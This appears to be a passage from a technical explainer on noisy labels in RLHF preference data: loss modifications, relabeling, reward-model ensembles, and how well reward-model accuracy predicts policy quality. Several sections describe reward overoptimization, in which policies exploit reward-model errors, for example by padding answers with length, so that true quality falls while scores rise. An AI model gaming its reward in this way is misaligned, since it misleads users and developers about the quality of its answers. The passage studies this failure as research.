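A harsher test is to reverse labels regardless of how close the answers are. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did this with HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which, according to the paper, is unlikely to prompt a quality check. With 30% reversed, a small reward model was still over 61% accurate. Accuracy fell to chance only when half the labels were reversed. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed.

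The Bradley-Terry model explains why the reward gaps shrink before accuracy falls. Suppose labelers prefer A to D 92% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.5. If a program then reverses 30% of the labels at random, A wins 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 8% = 67% of the time, and the best-fitting gap falls to 0.7. Against B, A's win rate falls from 73% to 59% and the gap from 1 to 0.37. A stays ahead in both pairs, as it would at any reversal rate below 50%.

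With enough data, random reversals therefore make a reward model less confident, with smaller gaps between its scores, but leave the order of those scores mostly intact. They do more harm with limited data, because there are too few labels for each kind of comparison for the errors to average out. The smaller gaps also affect policy training.

When half the labels are reversed, they contain no information about quality, but a reward model trained on them still does not score answers randomly. *Aligning to Illusions* found that such a model ordered answers by their length, so a reward model can learn a preference that no labeler expressed.

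### How noisy are the public datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Examples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
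| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The range is too wide to be explained by differences in labelers' care alone. Pan and colleagues' reward models take each answer separately and predict a high or low rating. That suits the first three datasets, which contain ratings of single answers. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, and a good answer can lose to a better one. A model given only the losing answer may predict a high rating, which contradicts the label even though nobody made a mistake.

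The results from *Aligning to Illusions* also cast doubt on the 39% figure for HH-RLHF. If that share of its preferences were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the held-out labels. The small model in that experiment matched more than 61% even when trained with a further 30% of the labels reversed.

The low estimates are also uncertain, because Cleanlab compares the labels with the predictions of a model trained on the same kind of labels. If most labelers make the same mistake, the model learns to make it too, and Cleanlab doesn't flag it. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so the 6.1% estimate for that dataset mainly shows that GPT-4's ratings follow a pattern another model can learn. People might disagree with many more of those ratings.

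Pan and colleagues treated the labels in the three datasets with low noise estimates as correct, then added errors by reversing some of them. Even with their method for filtering out wrong labels, reversing 20% of labels instead of 5% lowered the share of variation in the test labels that the model explained from 38% to 31% on HelpSteer and from 79% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Reversing high ratings twice as often as low ones, or the other way around, gave similar results.

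### Errors that labelers share

More labels reduce the effect of random errors, but they make a reward model learn labelers' shared errors more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) illustrates this with two equally good answers. If labelers' working conditions make them favor a certain tone, they might choose the answer with that tone 53% of the time instead of 50%. The loss is then lowest when that answer scores 0.12 points higher than the other. Random reversals would have left the choice rate at 50% and the score gap at zero.

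A gap of 0.12 hardly affects accuracy, but policy training can magnify it. Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.1 when they trained a policy to summarize news articles. By the formula for the best policy, a gap of 0.12 then multiplies the odds of producing the favored answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The 53% is illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure how large such biases are in practice.

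Ziegler and colleagues found a much larger preference shared by their labelers when they trained models to summarize. They had told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but had given no instruction about copying. The final policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human summary 89% of the time.

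Ziegler and colleagues found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate when the models copied, far more than when models paraphrased. But they conclude that the labelers were judging something different from the quality they had wanted the model to learn. They suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

Their agreement figures fit this explanation, if the appendix table is the correct version. Suppose authors and labelers all aim for the same right answer and make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. Then we can predict the agreement between the groups from the agreement within each group.

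| Task | Between authors | Between labelers | Between authors and labelers, predicted | Between authors and labelers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 62% | 38% | 47% | 44% |
| Reddit summaries | 61% | 46% | 52% | 38% |

For style, the measured figure matches the prediction within its margin of error, so the labelers appear to have had the same goal as the authors but to have been noisier. For summaries, labelers agreed with each other more than with the authors, which independent errors don't explain. A habit shared among the labelers would produce this pattern, but the evidence is limited because there were only 100 questions.

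OpenAI's next summarization project found no such gap. After more training and regular contact with the researchers, labelers agreed with them on 77% of a set of comparisons where the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Agreement would have been just as high if the researchers had taught the labelers a mistaken preference of their own, so the comparison can't detect errors that the two groups share.

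## Which changes to the loss or the data help against wrong labels?

Developers who suspect that some labels are wrong can change the loss so that each wrong label harms the reward model less. They can also look for the wrong labels and correct them, drop them or give them less weight. The evidence for correcting labels is stronger, but correction works only when something other than the original labels shows which ones are wrong.

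### Assuming that some answers are random

In their 2017 work on robots and games, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers completely at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes

probability of A over B = 0.9 × σ(r(A) - r(B)) + 0.05

When A scores one point higher than B, the prediction falls from 73% to 71%, and the loss for a label that prefers A rises from 0.313 to 0.345. The prediction stays between 5% and 95%, so the loss on any single label is at most 3.0.

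The random-answer assumption matters most when a label strongly contradicts the model's scores. Suppose the model scores A five points above B, but a labeler prefers B. The ordinary loss pushes B's score up and A's down with a strength of 0.99, nearly the maximum. With the random-answer assumption, the strength is only 0.11, because the loss treats the label as a probable mistake. The strength peaks at 0.63, when the model scores the rejected answer about 1.5 points higher, and falls as that gap grows. The drawback is that when the model has a large score gap in the wrong order, it also learns slowly from correct labels.

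Christiano and colleagues made this change because, they argue, people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the better choice is. The Bradley-Terry model instead predicts that mistakes almost vanish as the gap in reward between the two options grows. They say that this change and several others helped in early experiments. They later removed parts of their method one at a time but didn't test this one, so its own contribution is unknown.

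### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. If "gap" is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and ε is a small number such as 0.1, the loss is

loss = -(1 - ε) log σ(gap) - ε log σ(-gap)

In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues show that this is the same as

loss = -log σ(gap) + ε × gap

The derivation is for a judge model, where the gap is between the model's values for the tokens "A" and "B", but the algebra also holds for a scalar head. In the second form, smoothing adds ε to the loss for each point of gap. For the A-B pair, the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.413. The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model predicts 90%, and beyond that point training shrinks the gap. If an answer appears in only one comparison and the label is wrong, the gap therefore stops at 2.2 instead of growing without limit.

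When the model is confident, smoothing weakens the pull of a wrong label much less than the random-answer assumption does. If the model scores A five points above B and the label wrongly ranks B higher, the pull with smoothing is still 0.89.

The evidence on whether label smoothing helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 and call smoothing critical to their results, but they also cite experiments in which it made language models worse. Part of GRAM's lead over a plain judge model also comes from an extra training stage rather than from smoothing.

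How much label smoothing helps may depend on how clear the preferences are. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the public HH-RLHF conversations, each with the data in a different order. They measured how clear each preference was by averaging the score gap between the two answers across the ten models. On the clearest tenth of the pairs, training loss without smoothing quickly fell to nearly zero while validation loss rose, and smoothing improved accuracy considerably. On pairs with a small average gap, smoothing had almost no effect. This is plausible because smoothing mainly limits large gaps, and a model rarely develops large gaps between answers it can hardly tell apart.

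### Targets for the strength of a preference

Smoothing softens every label equally. A developer who knows more about a particular pair can give it its own target t, the probability that the model should aim for:

loss = -t log σ(gap) - (1 - t) log σ(-gap)

The loss is lowest when A's score minus B's equals log(t / (1 - t)), where t is the target. For a target of 0.73, that gap is about one point, and a pair already at that gap contributes no gradient. For a target of 0.5, the gap is zero.

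Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained this way. For its high-quality data, Cohere based the targets on the strength of people's preferences or on the predictions of several models. The most reliable pairs had a target of 0.999, and reliable ties had a target of 0.5. If the models' label contradicted the human one, Cohere moved the pair to the lower-quality data used in the first stage of training. The model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but Cohere gives no result for the same data with ordinary labels, so it is unclear how much the soft targets contributed.

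Christiano and colleagues also gave ties a target of 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses and found that dropping ties raised accuracy. This is weak evidence against a target of 0.5, because in the loss they print, a tied pair has a constant loss and no gradient, so keeping ties would not have pulled the two scores together.

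### Margins

A margin m also uses the strength of a preference, but it requires a larger gap when the preference is clearer:

loss = -log σ(gap - m)

With a margin of 1, the A-B pair has a loss of 0.693, the same as for equal scores without a margin. A has to lead by two points before the loss falls to its usual 0.313. The margin therefore widens the gaps between scores, which is the opposite of what smoothing does. The margin also makes a wrong label more harmful. If the labeler wrongly prefers B, the pull is 0.88 with the margin and 0.73 without it.

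The table compares the four changes for the A-B pair, with A one point ahead except in the last column.

| Loss | Loss if the labeler prefers A | Pull if the labeler prefers A | Pull if the labeler prefers B | Pull if the labeler prefers B and A leads by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 10% random answers | 0.345 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
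| Target of 0.73 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Margins can protect against wrong labels only if those labels tend to get small or negative margins, so their source matters. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, cite Meta's Llama 2 for the use of margins and note that the usual approach needs an extra annotation for every pair. Their own method, for chatbots that play characters, instead keeps the reward model's text-predicting layer and calculates the margin from it:

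m = text loss of the rejected answer - text loss of the preferred answer

The text loss is low when the layer assigns an answer high probability. If it assigns the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, the margin is negative and the label has less influence. With a margin of -1, the influence of a label that wrongly ranks B above A is 0.50 instead of 0.73.

Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement in ranking over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Their method also adds training pairs that the reward model selects, so the margin explains only part of the gain. One weakness of their formula is that it sums the loss over all of an answer's tokens, so long answers usually have a higher text loss. Egg answer A, with its clear steps, is longer than B, so the label that correctly prefers A would probably get a negative margin.

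*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also sets margins from the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the average gap across their ten models as the margin. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so they presumably meant to subtract it from the gap.

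They conclude that margins almost always help, but a margin alone did not prevent overfitting to wrong labels. Accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at about 4,500 updates and then declined, as it did with the ordinary loss. On validation labels from GPT-4, accuracy fluctuated widely. Training was stable when they also reversed or softened the suspicious labels.

Bao and colleagues tested four margin weights from 0 to 1, where a weight of 0 removes the margin. The best weight was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine. They chose the weight and the learning rate together from 80 combinations, so some of the variation between fields may be due to chance. Still, developers have a reason to test a margin on their own data before relying on it.

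### Several labels for one pair

In its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI got more reliable labels by taking the majority vote of three labelers, but it collected only one label for most pairs so that it could label as many pairs as possible.

A rough calculation supports that choice. If each label is right 84% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. The majority label then carries about 0.64 bits of information, while three single labels on different pairs carry 1.1 bits in total. Repeated labels are more useful for test data, where a wrong label marks a reward model's correct prediction as an error. Cohere used the majority choice of at least three people for its preference data on tool use.

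Majority labels also exaggerate preferences. If 73% of labelers prefer A to B, the majority of three labelers prefers A 82% of the time, and the fitted reward gap grows from 1 to 1.5. Developers can avoid this by using the share of votes as a soft target, such as 0.67 when two of three labelers prefer A.

### Dropping doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, they estimated the confidence level above which labels would agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out labels from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The researchers did use the confidence levels to clean the validation data they used to choose between reward models.

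Weak labels can help because labels that are right 60% of the time still push the reward model toward the correct ranking on average. Dropping labels should help mainly when a developer can find labels that are wrong more often than right. A labeler's low confidence doesn't identify such labels, since unsure labelers are usually still right slightly more than half the time.

### Reversing labels that models reject

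Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a group of labels that GPT-4 judged mostly wrong. For about a quarter of the training pairs, their ten reward models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. The researchers sorted the validation pairs by the average gap between the chosen answer's score and the rejected answer's, and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

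They also divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two groups with the lowest gaps did worse than random guessing on the validation set. After they reversed the labels in those two groups, training on the same pairs produced useful models.

This is compatible with OpenAI's experience. Stiennon and colleagues tried dropping labels made by people they had trained and monitored, and most of those labels were probably right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues picked out individual labels instead of whole categories, and they used a dataset whose labelers had agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

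Reversing labels can do harm, because not every label that goes against the majority is a mistake. If 27% of labelers prefer B to A, their labels are evidence that the two answers are fairly close. Reversing all of them would leave A winning every comparison, and the gap between the two scores could grow without limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results show signs of this. With the lowest tenth of labels reversed, the model's predictions moved close to 0 or 1 within about 5,000 updates, compared with 10,000 for ordinary training. They interpret the faster change as a sign that the model was learning people's true intent, but it could also mean that the model was becoming overconfident.

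### Checking labels with people and tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes relabeling on a much larger scale. Its researchers gathered 40 million pairs from public sources. People checked a small part of the data, and language models judged more pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labeled. The researchers filtered the rest with two reward models, one of them trained only on pairs that people had checked. They kept a pair if its label agreed with that model and with either the other reward model or the language models. This left 26 million pairs.

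In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the starting model, while adding checked pairs did. Adding back the rejected pairs with their labels reversed also helped, raising the final 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. That gain combines the effects of better labels and more data, since the model without the reversed pairs trained on fewer examples.

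The researchers also compared ways of checking the labels during the first round. When language models did all the checking, the average score rose by only 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. When people checked the labels, it rose by 2.3 points. A second experiment varied what the human checkers were given.

| What the people checking the labels had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No checking (starting model) | 71.0 | |
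| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and full instructions | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people checked a different set of pairs each time. Before the checking, models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be chance, but the largest is well above that. A second person who reads the same four egg answers may repeat the first labeler's mistake, but one who looks up boiling times can correct it.

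*Skywork-Reward-V2* also casts doubt on changes to the loss. Among reward models built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, those with modified losses had lower averages than the original Skywork model. Some differences were tiny, with one model averaging 71.0 against the original's 71.2. The researchers limit this conclusion to that group of models.

### Learning how much each pair should count

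A developer with a small set of trusted labels can use them to decide how much every other label should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each training pair a weight and minimize the weighted sum of the losses. A weight of 0.5 reduces the A-B pair's pull from 0.27 to 0.13, and a weight of 0 removes the pair. Weights can't be negative, so the method can ignore a wrong label but not reverse it.

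The program learns the weights in repeated steps. It trains the reward model for a while, measures its loss on the trusted set, and calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. It then raises each weight whose increase would have lowered the loss and reduces the others. Weights learned separately for each pair don't cover new pairs, so the program can instead learn a formula that calculates a weight from a pair's text. Driss and colleagues found that weights learned with a small model can work for a much larger one.

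In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model was trained on about 156,000 human preferences from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The trusted set held 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding, labeled by qualified people or by programs that check answers. On a separate test set of the same kind, the weighted model had a log loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three methods that select pairs instead of weighting them.

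The log loss was 15% lower than with equal weights. This implies a loss of about 0.68 for the unweighted model, which is hardly better than guessing on these technical questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving more weight to relevant pairs rather than less weight to wrong labels, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Leaving a share of the labels unmatched

Pan and colleagues train on ratings of single answers, not on pairs, and their method ignores ratings that conflict with those of similar answers. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here the material is the ratings, and the program matches them to the reward model's predictions. The cost of a match is

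cost = distance between the two answers' vectors + difference between rating and prediction

The vectors come from a fixed language model, so answers with similar content are close together. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rating. Pan and colleagues match only a fixed share, such as 90%, and leave out the worst matches. Suppose a labeler gave egg answer D a high rating by mistake. The answers closest to D also give wrong cooking times, and the model predicts low ratings for them, so any match for D's rating would be poor. The program leaves that rating out, so it doesn't affect that update.

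Pan and colleagues prove that the model's error on the true ratings is at most the matching loss plus a term for the remaining wrong labels. Leaving out bad ratings shrinks that term. But the guarantee covers only the answers that the program keeps, so it doesn't show that the model will do well on unusual answers. They also report that their method gets better results than other methods for noisy labels. A developer still has to choose the share to match, which requires guessing how many labels are wrong.

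Both Pan and colleagues and Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticize older methods that assume the same error rate for every example. Labelers make more errors on close or difficult pairs, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the older methods were poorly suited to preference data. Using the fixed 10% chance of a random answer, or smoothing with one ε for all pairs, also means assuming that every pair has the same error rate.

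### When most labelers make the same mistake

Errors that most labelers share are a harder problem. Suppose A is one point better than B. The table shows the score gap between A and B that a model would learn from unlimited labels in three situations. In the first, labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer A 73% of the time. In the second, they answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry, so they prefer A 71% of the time. In the third, they share a habit of choosing the shorter answer, B, so only 40% choose A. A negative gap means that the model scores B higher.

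| Method | No extra errors | 10% random answers | Shared habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.00 | 0.89 | -0.41 |
| Loss that assumes 10% random answers | 1.13 | 1.00 | -0.45 |
| Smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | -0.32 |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 1.65 | 1.49 | -0.73 |
| Majority of three labelers | 1.53 | 1.35 | -0.61 |

The loss that assumes some answers are random recovers the true gap when that assumption is right. Smoothing makes the gap too small even when the labels have no extra errors, so its benefit must come from limiting overfitting when labels are scarce. No method puts A ahead in the last column, and three increase B's lead.

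Methods that use models to identify wrong labels can fail in the same way. If most labelers favor short answers, ten reward models trained on their labels will too, and the labels that correctly rank A higher will look wrong. Reversing those labels would remove the last evidence in A's favor. Optimal transport has the same problem because it treats a rating as reliable when it fits the ratings of similar answers.

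Correcting a shared error requires information that doesn't depend on the habit that caused it. The people who checked labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had search engines and could run code, and Driss and colleagues' trusted set included answers that programs had verified. These checks work for boiling times and mathematics, but they help little with tone or style, where the only evidence is another person's opinion.

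## Does a better fit to held-out rankings give a better policy?

Ouyang and colleagues judged grouped training by accuracy and log loss on held-out rankings, but the purpose of a reward model is to train a policy. Reward models that rank held-out answers very badly produce bad policies. Among those that rank them reasonably well, accuracy predicts the quality of the policy much less, partly because training changes the policy until it writes answers unlike any that people ranked.

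### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

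They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n - (n - 1)/n, or 0.64 for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these formulas:

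best-of-n: gain = d(α - βd)

PPO: gain = d(α - β log d)

The number α describes the initial rise and β the later decline. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the highest gain is 1.25, reached when the program picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that lowers the true reward, although the small model's score keeps rising. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

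Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies could move further and gain more. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons even large reward models did little better than guessing. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same true reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave clearly more. The held-out losses followed the same pattern, at 0.684, 0.686 and 0.655 respectively.

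Gao and colleagues also asked whether reward models with the same held-out loss work equally well when a policy is optimized against them, regardless of model size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. The conditions favored held-out loss as a predictor, because all the models learned from one consistent labeler and scored answers from the same policy.

These experiments used GPT-3 models. A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proves in a simplified model that the gain is at most proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the comparisons therefore extends the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7. The paper's experiments with and without label noise fit this rule, but the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not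 train policies.

A policy trained with a judge model can also peak and then get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a policy that used the original, untrained judge was at 542. For judges that answered without reasoning, training the judge helped throughout, and the policy peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. The paper also finds that the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed tests need not produce the best policy.

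### Does accuracy predict the policy's quality?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' accuracy on the paper's benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

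| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from a different chat model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first group, reward models almost 19 points apart produced equally good policies. The correlation between the two columns for those nine models is about -0.26, which could easily be chance. Two of them were trained at the same high learning rate and differed only in the number of epochs. Going from one epoch to three caused clear overfitting, lowering the held-out benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8 and the best-of-16 result from 51.5 to 48.0, but the PPO policy's average fell only from 60.7 to 60.2.

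The most accurate of the 17 reward models gave the best result when used to pick one of 16 answers, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Both tests started from the same policy, so the reward model evidently ranked the starting policy's answers well. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 from that policy, and PPO usually moves a policy further. The reward model may have become unreliable as training changed the answers, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

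Other recent studies also find weak correlations. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the source of true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that scores on its benchmark have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both correlations are higher than those for the two older benchmarks in the comparison.

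For judge models, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and the quality of the trained policies. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and this narrow range makes it hard to detect any relationship. A score that also accounted for the judges' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

*Nemotron-Cascade* found that a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy. It compared reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the largest trained the best policy for open-ended chat. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher.

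A large improvement in held-out accuracy is therefore more likely to improve the policy than a small one. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how much grouping improved accuracy, so we can't tell from their result alone how much grouping improved the policy.

### The size of the gaps

Policy training depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a policy mostly writes answers like B and C to the egg question. One reward model scores A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 0.5 and -0.5, and another scores them at 2, 0.51, 0.5 and -0.5. Both order all six pairs correctly, but the second scores B only 0.01 above C, so training on it does very little to shift the policy from C to B.

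Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. When the variance of these scores is small, the gradient is also small and stays small for a long time. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 over the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

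The experiment to test the theory used six reward models, all on the same overall scale. Five were trained on different mixtures of answers from the policy itself and from other language models. The sixth was built to rank every pair correctly but give likely answers similar scores. The table shows four of the six.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
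|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Built to have small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of policy training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and -0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either did alone, at 0.94.

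The artificial model contributes to the negative correlation, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary models, those with more variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers, so their results alone can't separate the effects of variance and accuracy. The advantage of large gaps can also be temporary. In longer training, a policy trained with an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse. For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

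Log loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores, but overconfidence alone is easy to fix. In the formula for the best policy, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty strength β, so a developer can correct inflated scores by rescaling them. Rescaling can't fix a reward model that gives high scores to an odd phrase it has memorized.

### Which errors matter?

Two reward models can make the same number of errors on different kinds of answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the weights of training pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. But accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer had the extra length or formatting. They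 didn't train policies, but a policy could plausibly raise its score much more easily with the original model by adding text and formatting.

Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on the policy. An error is usually harmless if the answer still scores below the policy's current average, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. For example, confusing egg answers C and D does little harm if the policy's average score is already 1. Errors about answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect. The best-known harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm if the policy writes that answer often, because the policy may keep writing it for a long time before training shifts it to better answers.

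Some scoring errors help the policy improve. Suppose the policy often writes a good answer, B, and rarely writes a better one, A. Correct scores would first make B more common, since the policy gets many more chances to learn from it, and A might become rarer for a while. Scoring B too low prevents this and can lead the policy to A sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if A starts out rare enough. The proof covers a simplified policy in which learning about one answer doesn't affect the others.

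They also used this classification to adjust the accuracy measure so that an error no longer counts if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but the correlation still didn't exceed 0.4.

### Answers unlike the ranked ones

Random errors in the scores can't by themselves explain why true reward falls. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Choosing higher scores then gives less improvement than expected, but never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the ranked data, the policy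 might keep adding text long after it has stopped helping.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on unfamiliar answers in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They rewrote prompts from existing tests, collected answers from 20 language models, and selected the answer pairs on which two reward models' scores differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each pair. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its disputed pairs. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scores only 75.8 on RewardBench 2 but came first, with 91.6%. These percentages cover only disputed pairs, so the last-placed model may still rank most ordinary pairs correctly. People might also disagree with Claude's choices.

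Collecting rankings of the latest policy's answers and training the reward model on them makes its training data resemble what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing PPO training into k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each stage add up to d.

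A reward model can also stay reliable without new labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model on questions with known answers. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. The run was short, and questions with clear answers are an easier case than human preferences.

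### Do several reward models make fewer mistakes?

If harmful errors come from chance events in one training run, other runs on the same data should make different errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds and combined their outputs, which makes the group an ensemble. Another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied the labels and the true reward.

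They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose all five models score egg answer A at 2, and four score D at -0.5, but the fifth wrongly scores it 13. D's average is 2.2, so averaging would put D ahead of A. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance would keep A ahead.

With correct labels, all three methods prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and raised the final true reward by about 30% over a single reward model. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75%, but only the two more cautious methods still prevented the true reward from declining, while averaging did not. These gains are measured at n = 12,500 and would be smaller if optimization against the single reward model stopped at its best point.

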